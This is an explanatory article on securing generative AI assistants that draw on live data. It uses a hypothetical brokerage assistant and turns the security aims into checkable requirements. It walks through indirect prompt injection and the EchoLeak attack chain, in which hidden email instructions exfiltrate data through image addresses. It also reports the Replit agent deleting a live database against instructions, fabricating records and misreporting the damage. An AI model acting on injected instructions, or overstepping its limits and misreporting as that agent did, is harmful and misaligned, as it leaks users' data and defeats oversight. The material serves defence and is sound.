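# Security requirements for generative AI models that use live data

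## How live data reaches a generative model, and what can go wrong

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images or other media resembling the material it was trained on. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use the model. On its own, the model can draw only on its training data, so it cannot give today's share price or summarise an email that arrived this morning. Developers therefore connect models to live data, which reaches a model while it is in use and includes web pages, messages, price feeds, sensor readings and output from other programs. The security of the resulting system depends on what data gets in, what the model can access and reveal, and whether the system keeps doing the job its owner built it for.

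A hypothetical brokerage offers its customers an assistant that answers questions about their holdings, current prices and company news, and prepares orders at their request. Almost everything useful in its answers comes from live data.

### What the model works on

A text model processes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The model's input at any moment, which can include text, images or sound, is its context window. When a brokerage customer asks why a share fell today, the question is a small part of that window. The window also contains the system prompt, which comes before the question and gives the developer's standing instructions for the application, as well as the earlier turns of the conversation and any data the surrounding software has fetched.

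Some live data reaches the model through retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and places the results in the context window. Most of the rest comes through tool calls. In a tool call, the model outputs a request for another program to do something, such as look up a price or read a mailbox. Ordinary software carries out the request, usually through an API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs), and puts the reply into the context window.

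A system that repeats this loop is an agent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, breaks the loop into six steps. The agent receives its prompts, may retrieve documents, may reason about a plan, generates a tool call, has software execute the call, and adds the result to its context. Each pass brings in more live data, which shapes the next request. One question about a falling share price might lead the agent to query the brokerage's own records, query an exchange and search the news. The brokerage and the exchange write their own replies, but the news search could return text written by anyone able to publish a web page.

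### Three routes in, and how long an error lasts

Suppose a web page reports, falsely, that a company has stopped its dividend. If the page enters the context window for one answer, one customer gets a wrong answer. The error can colour the rest of that conversation, because the page may stay in the window, but it disappears when the conversation ends. (What the customer did about it may not. A sale made on the false report stays made.)

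The same page might instead enter a store that later answers draw on, such as the document collection the assistant searches or its memory (notes it keeps between conversations). The error then lasts until somebody finds and deletes the entry, and it can reach customers whose questions never led to the original page. A Sophos practitioner writing in SC Media compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session, and advises logging each write to memory as a security event.

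Further training incorporates live data into the model's weights. If the brokerage trains its model each quarter on recent news and customer conversations, the false report may influence answers even when the search returns a correct article, and deleting a stored document won't remove that influence. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes two kinds of remedy. The developer can retrain the model, from scratch or from a saved earlier state, which removes the data's influence but takes a great deal of computing. Or the developer can adjust the weights to reduce the influence approximately, which takes less computing but gives a weaker guarantee. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Security*, point out that a model must be trained on new data repeatedly to keep its knowledge current, so the exposure continues.

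### Why data can act as an instruction

Conventional programs usually keep commands and data apart. A database engine, for example, can distinguish the command in a query from a customer's surname. A language model has no such division. Developers use separators to mark the system prompt, the user's question and the fetched data in the context window, but Wang and colleagues explain that the model still processes the whole window as one sequence. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the same point in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where he writes that the model only ever predicts the next token.

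Generative models are useful because they follow instructions written in plain language, but this also makes them vulnerable, because such instructions can appear anywhere in the data they read. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in data that a model will read on another person's behalf, and the model then acts on them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides text in a CV asking for approval, and the model may treat that text as part of its task.

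*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of these attacks. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own applications built on GPT-4. They found that text on a web page could steer Bing Chat's browser sidebar even when visitors could not see the text. They compared reading untrusted data to running a stranger's code. They also described instructions that copy themselves into a system's memory and so outlast the session, and emails that could make a mail assistant send similar emails onward. Their demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. The models they tested are long out of date, but newer models still read instructions and data in the same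 sequence of tokens.

Developers have since trained models to prioritize the operator's instructions over anything in fetched data, and they mark fetched data more clearly. These measures make a successful injection less likely, but they don't create a security boundary, a point where ordinary software controls what may pass, because the model still has to infer from the text which words count as instructions.

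### Three failures, none of which needs an attacker

The owner of a system has to prevent information leaks, behaviour the owner did not intend, and answers that rest on false or stale data. Injection, which gets most of the attention, is one cause of these failures. An attacker or an ordinary mistake can bring about any of them.

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, accidentally leaked data. Organisations can attach sensitivity labels to emails and files and set a policy that keeps Copilot Chat from processing labelled items. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error let Copilot pick up confidential items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. The labels were correct and the policy was in place, but the software failed to enforce them. Customers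 reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Microsoft confirmed the fault. Models can also leak data without such a bug. Zhu and colleagues note that a model asked only for totals and summaries of a sensitive dataset will occasionally reveal an individual record.

The standard example of a failure in a model's own behaviour is the 2025 Replit incident. *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, Help Net Security's summary of a report by the security project OWASP, describes how a coding assistant deleted a live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The assistant then fabricated thousands of records and wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. No outsider was involved, but OWASP argues that an attacker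 would exploit the same permissions through prompt injection, so narrowing them addresses both problems.

False data can also reach a model without an attacker. Greshake and colleagues describe early search chatbots that made factual errors and then cited one another's errors as sources, without any adversarial prompting. Stale data is harder to notice. If the brokerage's price feed stalls at 10:14 and the assistant quotes that price at 11:00, the number looks normal, and the customer trades on a wrong price. The assistant has done the task it was built for, and controls on secrecy would not have helped because it leaked nothing.

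### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together put a system at risk of leaking data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Untrusted content here is anything that someone other than the operator or the authorised user could have written or altered. A system with all three capabilities can read an attacker's instructions in that content, collect private data as instructed, and send it out.

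The brokerage's assistant has all three capabilities almost by accident. It reads customers' holdings, it reads news pages, and it has an output channel, meaning any path by which information can leave the system. That channel may be only the ability to show a link or an image in a reply, since a web address can carry data to whoever runs the server it points to. Designers tend to undercount these channels. Removing one of the three capabilities blocks this kind of theft, but it doesn't stop a false news report from misleading a customer, because that doesn't require any data to leave the system.

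### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows the three capabilities at work in a product that large companies were using. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Their account is *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based only on published material, adds a timeline and an analysis of defences.

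Anyone outside the organisation could send an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched the sources that employee could access, including the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. The results included the outsider's email, which entered the context window alongside the company's own documents.

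The hidden instructions could then reach anything in that context window, which Ravia says included the chat history, the items Copilot had fetched from the organisation's data, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. An item had to be in the context to leak, so the attack could not expose everything the employee could open, but it could still expose far more than the sender of an email should be able to access.

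Copilot's reply contained an image whose web address included the stolen text. The program displaying the reply requested the image automatically, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but one of its own services on the approved list would relay the request to an outside server. Two other safeguards had already failed: a classifier meant to catch injected instructions in incoming text, and a filter meant to strip outside links from replies.

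Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published the advisory on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft stated that no customers were affected. Few details of the repair are public. Reddy and Gujral report, second-hand, that Copilot now strips some links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that new options keep external communications out of certain contexts. Ravia believes that no setting available to customers' administrators would have prevented the attack, which matters to buyers judging whether such a system is fit for use.

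Reddy and Gujral also mapped which defences ought to have stopped which step. They expect that separating untrusted text inside the prompt would not, by itself, have closed the automatic exit, and that strict control of outgoing network requests would have. This is reasoning rather than experiment, but it fits the record. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases of data theft by injection in commercial AI products, from April 2023 to February 2025, and observes that vendors usually fixed them by closing the way out. (The list also tempers Reddy and Gujral's remark that such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak. What was new was that the victim did not have to do anything, and that almost any data in the context could go.)

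Blocking one route for leaking data does not make the model harder to mislead. In 2026 Microsoft published *CVE-2026-42824*, a record of another flaw in the same product, which had by then been fully mitigated. Microsoft described it in nearly the same words as EchoLeak, as command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The similar wording does not prove that the two flaws share a mechanism, but it is consistent with the view of Google's security team. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

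### What attackers are actually doing

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, as were most of the famous cases. Google searched the public web for real attacks and published the results on 23 April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. Its analysts used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. They searched for known injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each candidate, and checked the remainder by hand. They had to filter the results because most raw hits were harmless, often articles about prompt injection.

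Many of the remaining injections were petty. Some page authors had planted joke instructions to change an assistant's tone, or guidance on how to summarise their page. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. Some site owners tried to drive AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that streams endless text. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others to delete the files on a user's machine. Google judged these to be crude and mostly the work of individuals experimenting. It found no significant use of the stronger techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

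The most widely repeated figure is a 32% relative rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post doesn't give the page counts behind that percentage, so the rise could be large or only a few pages. The archive also omits most social media, and a search for known phrases misses new ones. A study of web pages also could not have found an email like the one in EchoLeak. The safest reading is that people are trying such attacks on the open web, clumsily and somewhat more often than before, but we don't know how many a given system will face. A low average across billions of web pages should not reassure the brokerage much, because an attack on its assistant could put money at risk.

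### Do the usual security tools still work?

Zhu and colleagues argued in 2024 that many standard computer security methods suit generative models poorly. Those methods are designed for systems made of separate parts whose behaviour engineers can predict. A generative model is one large part whose behaviour they cannot predict well, and attacking it is more like conning an employee than exploiting a technical flaw. Two years later, some of the paper's objections have held up better than others.

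Parameterised queries are the standard defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot that can only hold data. Zhu and colleagues rightly point out that a language model has no such slot, because it works out what to do from the same text that supplies the data. David C reaches the same conclusion, and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

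Filters have done no better than researchers predicted. The researchers expected fixed rules to fail because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways, and they thought a working filter would need some intelligence of its own. The EchoLeak attack got past a trained classifier, so that kind of intelligence was not enough in that case.

Many important repairs to a generative AI system happen in the software around the model's weights, as Willison's list of data-leak routes that vendors have closed shows, and a vendor can make those repairs quickly. Patching the weights themselves is still difficult, because nobody can neatly correct one behaviour without disturbing others.

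They thought sandboxing, which means running a program in isolation to limit the damage it can do, was unpromising for systems connected to browsers and live APIs. The SC Media article reports that most agent software now ships with some form of sandboxing, though users often have to switch it on. Sandboxing limits what a hijacked agent can reach outside its task, but it does not stop the agent from misusing the access that the task requires, and EchoLeak needed only that access.

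The argument over access control matters most for anyone building a system. Zhu and colleagues allowed that an application could restrict data and tools according to who is asking, but doubted it could go much further, since nobody can say in advance what an open-ended request will need. As a general verdict, this now looks too pessimistic. The brokerage can use ordinary code to ensure that the assistant queries only the logged-in customer's account, and injected text cannot change that. David C recommends this kind of limit, and also a stricter one under which a model processing a party's text has no more privileges than that party. Under that rule, a stranger's email could not have made a model retrieve a company's documents.

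Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Those that enforced strict limits on actions cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. They also found that many defences score well on existing tests because they suppress fetched data, and the tests seldom include tasks that depend on it. Customers often set such tasks. For example, a customer might tell the assistant to sell if the quarterly report shows a loss, and a rule that stops actions from depending on live data would block that request. Zhu and colleagues advised against letting models take sensitive actions, such as spending money, until better defences exist. The brokerage partly follows that advice by having its assistant prepare orders for the customer to confirm. For the remaining cases, David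 C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the risk that is left may be a poor use for a language model.

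## Turning the security properties into requirements that can be checked

To judge whether a system's remaining risk is tolerable, its owner must know where its data flows and what limits each flow. Phrases such as "approved data only" and "bounded access" don't specify either. Two engineers can disagree about whether an assistant's access is bounded and have no way to find out who is right. A requirement is checkable if an outsider with the system's logs could show that the system had broken it.

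To turn the security properties into requirements that can be checked, the system's owner lists its parts, draws the data flows between them, marks who could write each data item and who may see it, and then writes one requirement for each flow.

### Listing the parts

The brokerage's assistant reads a licensed price feed, public news pages and customers' emails. It can look up an account, draft email replies, and place an order once the customer has confirmed it. It also uses the account database, a collection of company documents, its notes from earlier conversations, and the logs.

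The output channels take longer to find. The chat reply, the drafted email and the order are obvious, but a news search also sends data out, because the search company receives the query, which could contain a customer's name and holdings. If the brokerage rents its model from another firm, that firm receives the whole context window every time the model runs. GovTech's *Generative AI*, a set of controls for the Singapore government's own software, covers this channel in control GA-9. An outside provider that handles sensitive government data must agree by contract to keep inputs and outputs for no more than 24 hours, and not to train on them. An auditor can check the contract for the 24-hour limit.

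Anyone who follows ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, must keep the list. Provision 5.2.1-1 calls for a comprehensive inventory of assets and their connections. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, adds that each entry should name an accountable owner, a business purpose, the data and systems the agent can reach, and the actions it can take.

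### Drawing the flows and marking them

The owner then draws an arrow wherever data passes from one part to another. Tools need arrows in both directions, because the assistant sends out an account number and gets back a record. The returning arrow is easy to forget, but *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published this guidance in May 2026.

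Next to each source, the owner writes down who could have written its contents. Only the exchange and the licensed vendor write the price feed. Anyone who can publish a page can write news, and anyone who knows the brokerage's address can send an email. The brokerage runs the account database, but it may still contain text written by strangers. For example, each incoming transfer may carry a payment reference that the sender typed. If the account lookup returns that field, the sender's text enters the context window. The owner therefore marks individual fields rather than whole databases.

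The owner also marks who may see each item. A customer's holdings are for that customer and a few named employees, while a share price may be for anyone the data licence covers.

With both sets of marks in place, the owner can look for paths from something a stranger can write to something that matters. OpenAI recommends tracing these paths and finding the independent boundary on each, a control that still holds when the agent is mistaken or manipulated. On the brokerage's drawing, one path runs from an email through the context window to the account lookup, and back out in a drafted reply. Another runs from a news page to an order. Where no ordinary software blocks the path, the owner must add a requirement or remove a flow. Removing a flow is usually less work. For example, the assistant doesn't need to load remote images in its replies, so the brokerage turns that feature off.

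### From "bounded access" to a sentence the system can fail

A first draft of the requirement for the second property might read, "The assistant shall have appropriately bounded access to customer data." Many published controls are not much more specific. Control IE.ACA-2 in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, for instance, restricts model access to "minimum necessary privileges". Nobody could fail a system on that wording alone, although the reason RAND gives for each control helps a builder understand its purpose.

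The first change should be to apply the requirement to the account service instead of the language model. No one can guarantee what data the model will request, but the account service is ordinary software, so its developers can guarantee what data it will return.

It then needs a limit. The service returns records only for the logged-in customer, and no more than 50 per session, so that an attacker who hijacks a session can't extract ten years of transactions. (Fifty is an invented figure, and a real firm would base its limit on how many records ordinary questions use.) The limit has to apply to every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. When an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent keeps using the old approval and can reach account functions that should require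 a fresh check each time.

The evidence is the brokerage's log, which should record the customer behind each request as well as the assistant that made it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks normal throughout because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity.

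Finally, the requirement needs an owner, a named person with the authority to shut off the data flow. The finished requirement has all four parts: "On every request, the account service shall return only the logged-in customer's records, and at most 50 records per session. A daily report on the service's log shall show no mismatches. The customer data manager is responsible."

Writing the requirement this way exposes a gap in how it handles email. Customers don't log in to send an email, so the account service would return nothing for an emailed question. The brokerage decides that a session opened by an email gets no account data, because a sender's address is too easy to fake to replace a login. The assistant drafts a general reply, and an employee adds any personal details before sending it.

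### The brokerage's requirements

A real system would need dozens of these sentences. The table gives one for each property, again with invented numbers.

| Property | Flow | Requirement | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved data | News pages to context window | The retrieval service shall pass on pages only from publishers on the approved list, and shall label each page untrusted. | Daily comparison of logged addresses and labels with the list; no mismatches | Head of market data |
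| Bounded access | Account database to context window | On every request, the account service shall return only the logged-in customer's records, at most 50 per session. | Daily report on the access log; no mismatches | Customer data manager |
| Boundaries | Context window to order system | The order system shall refuse an order unless the customer has confirmed its share, quantity and price limit on a screen that the order system itself produces. | Daily match of executed orders to confirmations; none unmatched | Head of trading operations |
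| Streams and API calls | Price feed to context window | During trading hours, the price gateway shall withhold any price more than 15 seconds old and report it as unavailable. | Monthly drill that stalls the feed; no stale price gets through | Market data engineering lead |
| Intended behaviour | Context window to reply | The assistant shall state prices, holdings and order status correctly in at least 99% of the replies that mention them. | Weekly check of 500 such replies against source records; at most 5 wrong | Product manager for the assistant |

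The requirements in the first four rows apply to ordinary software and set absolute limits, so even one mismatch is a fault that somebody must explain. The last row has to apply to the assistant itself, because no other component decides the wording of its replies, and the best available limit is a rate. A rate can sound stricter than it is. If the assistant mentions prices or holdings in 10,000 replies a day, requiring 99% of them to be correct still allows 100 wrong replies a day.

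Under the boundaries row, the customer must confirm the exact order, and an example in OpenAI's guide shows why a spending cap would not be enough. An agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An order for £500 of shares could also pass every size limit without the customer having wanted it.

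Some requirements look precise but can't be met as written. GovTech's control GA-16 calls for safeguards ensuring that content from the live web "cannot be interpreted or executed as instructions". No one can currently guarantee this for a language model. GovTech recommends filtering pages and marking where they begin and end, which is worth doing but only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in them. The brokerage can instead write requirements about consequences, such as that the order system must refuse an unconfirmed order whatever a news page contains. GovTech's next control, GA-17, is easier to check because it calls for the builder to record where each retrieved page came from. GA-18 covers accuracy and leaves the target to the application's owner, which is why the brokerage chooses its own target of 99%.

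### What ETSI's standard demands

A customer or an auditor may ask how the brokerage's table relates to official texts. The closest match is the standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard sorts its provisions by role. A firm that builds a system is a Developer, and one that runs it is a System Operator. The brokerage is both, because it adapts a model and then deploys it.

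In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI does not allow "must", except in quotations. A firm that claims to conform has to meet every "shall" that applies to it, but may depart from a "should".

| Property | Closest ETSI provision | Force | What the brokerage still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved data | 5.2.1-4.1: check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model | Shall | Which checks apply to data that arrives during use |
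| Bounded access | 5.1.2-6: grant permissions on other systems only as the system's functions require, and assess their risk | Shall | Which records, and how many |
| Boundaries | 5.2.2-1: evaluate access controls and identify measures to secure APIs, models and data | Shall | Where software must be able to refuse |
| Streams and API calls | 5.1.2-2: design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Shall | How old a price may be |
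| Intended behaviour | 5.4.2-2 and 5.4.2-4: analyse logs and monitor performance over time | Should | What counts as a wrong answer, and how many are too many |

ETSI sets no numerical threshold for any of these. Two of the provisions also leave gaps that matter for live data. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 concerns the design of the model and requires the checks to be repeated when the developer revises it, for instance because the model keeps learning. Read literally, it doesn't require a check when a new news page arrives and the model hasn't been revised, although 5.1.2-2 covers unexpected inputs in general terms. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions but only recommends analysing the logs, so the brokerage could meet the mandatory part without ever reading them. The brokerage's table closes this second gap by making a daily or weekly check part of each requirement.

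### The EU AI Act

A brokerage can choose whether to adopt ETSI's standard, but the EU AI Act is law. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems to achieve an appropriate level of all three (paragraph 1), and the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it (paragraph 3). Systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities (paragraph 5). This plausibly covers indirect prompt injection, though the article does not use the term. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs (paragraph 4).

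Article 15 contains no figure for an appropriate level. Paragraph 2 instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance aid from a German research institute, turns the duties into yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and limits, and whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. These items make an audit easier, but a provider whose system has a poor error rate and failed a robustness test could still answer yes to both.

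The article doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026, applies it from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A high-risk system on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

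The brokerage's assistant may not be high-risk. The uses listed in Annex III include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Answering questions and passing on confirmed orders don't obviously fit any of these. Having the assistant judge whether a customer may borrow money to trade would bring it closer to credit assessment, so the brokerage should take legal advice before adding that feature.

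### NIST and OWASP

NIST's work on generative systems is unfinished. It is preparing overlays that select and adapt controls for particular kinds of AI system from SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* gives the project's new name, which replaced COSAiS on 20 October 2026 because of an executive order on terminology. The only overlay text available there is an annotated outline from January 2026 for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify. The overlays a brokerage would want, for generative assistants and for agents, are still proposals. In slides from a meeting in May, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST planned the series for 2026 to early 2027.

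NIST's other project applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. Commenters asked for more material on agents, and at the May meeting NIST was still discussing where to put it. One sample entry on the slides would give each agent its own traceable identity with tightly limited access, and would keep passwords and keys out of prompts. The draft ranks such items by priority but doesn't set pass marks. For now, the brokerage can use the existing SP 800-53 controls, which NIST expects to be largely the same for AI as for other software.

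OWASP publishes ranked lists of risks rather than requirements, so they contain no "shall" statements or thresholds. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (more power to act than the task needs), supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical indexes behind many document searches), and improper output handling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running despite relatively few recorded cases, so the ranking is not a count of attacks. OWASP has a separate top ten for agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate lists as further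 reading.

A list like this is most useful for finding rows missing from a table of requirements. Nothing in the brokerage's table stops one question from setting off thousands of paid searches, which is OWASP's sixth risk, so the brokerage adds a cap on tool calls per question. It also adds a rule that no password or key may appear in the system prompt, to address the eighth risk, hidden context exposure, which *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) describes as having risen in prominence.

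### Meta's Rule of Two

Some designs are risky enough that the owner should change them before writing detailed requirements. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick test for these. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
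- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a record or an order. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader, because it covers forged orders as well as stolen documents. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

The brokerage's email sessions pass the test because they have no access to account data. The chat fails because it reads public news (A), looks up accounts (B), and places orders and sends search queries (C).

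Dropping A would mean giving up public news and relying on the price feed and the brokerage's own documents. Without B, the assistant could discuss the market but not the customer's holdings. The brokerage prefers to keep both and put controls on C. Orders already need the customer's confirmation. For links, the brokerage follows Meta's example of a travel assistant, which may open only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones the agent has composed. For search queries, it uses Meta's rule that a session may change configuration partway through if the change is one-way and breaks the attack path. The chat can therefore search the news freely until a customer's account enters the context window, after which ordinary software blocks further searches. The drawback is that a customer who then wants more news has to start a new session.

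Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that the rule makes agents less useful when it removes a capability, and shifts the burden to users when it requires their approval, a task they are known to fail at. Many of the most useful requests do need all three properties. For example, "Sell my shares if the quarterly report shows a loss" requires reading an outside document, accessing a private account and placing an order. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that some popular uses, such as background processes, won't fit the rule cleanly.

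Approval catches some errors better than others. A customer who sees "sell 200 shares" on the confirmation screen knows whether they wanted to do that, but they probably can't tell whether the report that prompted the sale was genuine. Approvals also work better when they are rare, because someone who confirms forty things a day stops reading them. ETSI's provision 5.1.4-3 requires a firm that relies on human oversight to control a risk to design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective. The brokerage could meet this requirement by adding deliberately faulty drafts to the queue of email replies that employees approve, and counting how many they catch.

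Alternatively, the system can use two sessions. The first reads the quarterly report and has no access to accounts. It fills in a form whose fields accept only a company from a fixed list, a date and a profit figure. The second, which can see the account and prepare an order, receives the form but not the report. The form has no field that can carry instructions hidden in the report, so the system can handle the customer's request without either session having all three properties. The form would still accept a false profit figure. Meta acknowledges that its rule is meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection and does not address misinformation in an answer, an agent's own mistakes, or excessive privileges.

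### Should a brokerage build this at all?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give it broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Read literally, this advice rules out an assistant that reads people's finances and places their orders, because that work is sensitive and not low-risk. The advice is not law, and the agencies give no threshold for "low-risk", though they suggest judging actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

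Agents are already used for more than low-risk work. The agencies note at the start that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their advice would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk work. For example, they want both human approval and agreement among several agents before a high-stakes action. OpenAI, which sells agents, writes for firms whose agents handle invoices and customer records. It asks for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes a record or contacts a customer, but it doesn't advise against giving agents such work.

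The two documents mostly agree on the controls. Both recommend minimal access, human approval for serious actions, and a gradual start. They differ on whether a firm can gather enough evidence to expand an agent's powers. OpenAI suggests expanding them as a team gains evidence that its limits on the agent work. The agencies think gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

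Each view fits a different part of the system. The brokerage can test thoroughly whether its order system refuses unconfirmed orders, because the system is ordinary software and the test has a yes-or-no answer. It is much less able to establish how the model will behave when it reads a page nobody anticipated. The decision to let the assistant do sensitive work should therefore rest on tests of the ordinary software. The brokerage could launch with prices and news only, add read-only access to accounts after some months without a mismatch in the logs, and connect the order system last. If a feature is safe only when the model judges correctly, the brokerage should follow the agencies' advice.

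Singapore's government handles the same question by requiring approval instead of giving a general warning. GovTech's control GA-23 requires public-facing and agentic applications to have their security plans signed off before limited testing and to be reviewed by a central AI group before deployment. A brokerage could similarly have someone outside the product team decide whether the assistant may take on each new task and sign the decision.

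## Admitting only approved data

The brokerage's requirements allow news into the context window only from publishers on an approved list. A source is approved when a named owner has checked its identity and admitted it for a stated purpose. But a page from a genuine source can still be wrong, licensed for some other use, or changed since anyone looked at it. Approval therefore takes four separate checks: that the source is who it claims to be, that nobody has altered the content, that the brokerage may use the content in this way, and that the content is fit for the purpose.

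### What each check can and cannot show

Ordinary software checks each sender's identity against an allow-list, which names the only sources it will accept. A website uses a certificate to prove that it controls its address, and a data vendor usually has to present a secret key as well. These checks show only that the sender currently holds the address or key, so they still pass if a thief has copied the key or a stranger has bought an address that the publisher let lapse.

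The software checks for alteration with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, so a recipient who knows the right hash can detect any change. A digital signature ties the hash to a private key, so the recipient can check whose key signed the file. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends using both and having anyone who revises a dataset sign the revision. Neither tool shows whether the content was true or harmless when someone signed it.

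Permission to use a source depends on a record of what its licence allows and the purpose for which the owner admitted it. The brokerage's price licence might allow the assistant to quote prices to customers but not allow the firm to train a model on them. The record should be machine-readable so that software can automatically keep the price feed out of training jobs. NSA treats missing or altered metadata (information describing a dataset) as a security risk and recommends checking that it is complete before training. The same record can hold the licence terms. Even a complete record can't prove that the vendor had the right to sell the data.

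Software should check that each item is fit to use by testing it against written rules, a step called validation. A rule might require a price to be a positive number, in the expected currency and within 20% of the previous price. Items that break a rule go into quarantine, a store the model cannot read, until a person releases or deletes them. The software should also fail closed, meaning it refuses any item it can't finish checking. Validation catches malformed and absurd data but misses plausible errors, such as a price of 412p that should have been 421p. The 20% rule will also quarantine a correct share price on the day a company collapses, when customers most want to see it, so somebody has to be on duty to release it.

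### Strangers' words from an approved source

The brokerage runs its own mail server, so it can be sure that an email came from its own inbox, but much less sure who wrote it. News sites pose the same problem, because readers write the comments, advertisers write the adverts, and the article may repeat a press release. Even the account database contains payment references that strangers typed. EchoLeak depended on this difference between source and author, because the outsider's email reached Copilot from the employee's own mailbox, a source the company had good reason to approve.

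The safest rule is to give content the trust level of the least trusted person who could have written it, regardless of which system delivered it. Under this rule, emails, comments, payment references and news articles are all untrusted. Approving their source allows the assistant to read them and report what they contain, but not to follow instructions in them or treat them as sufficient grounds for an action such as selling shares.

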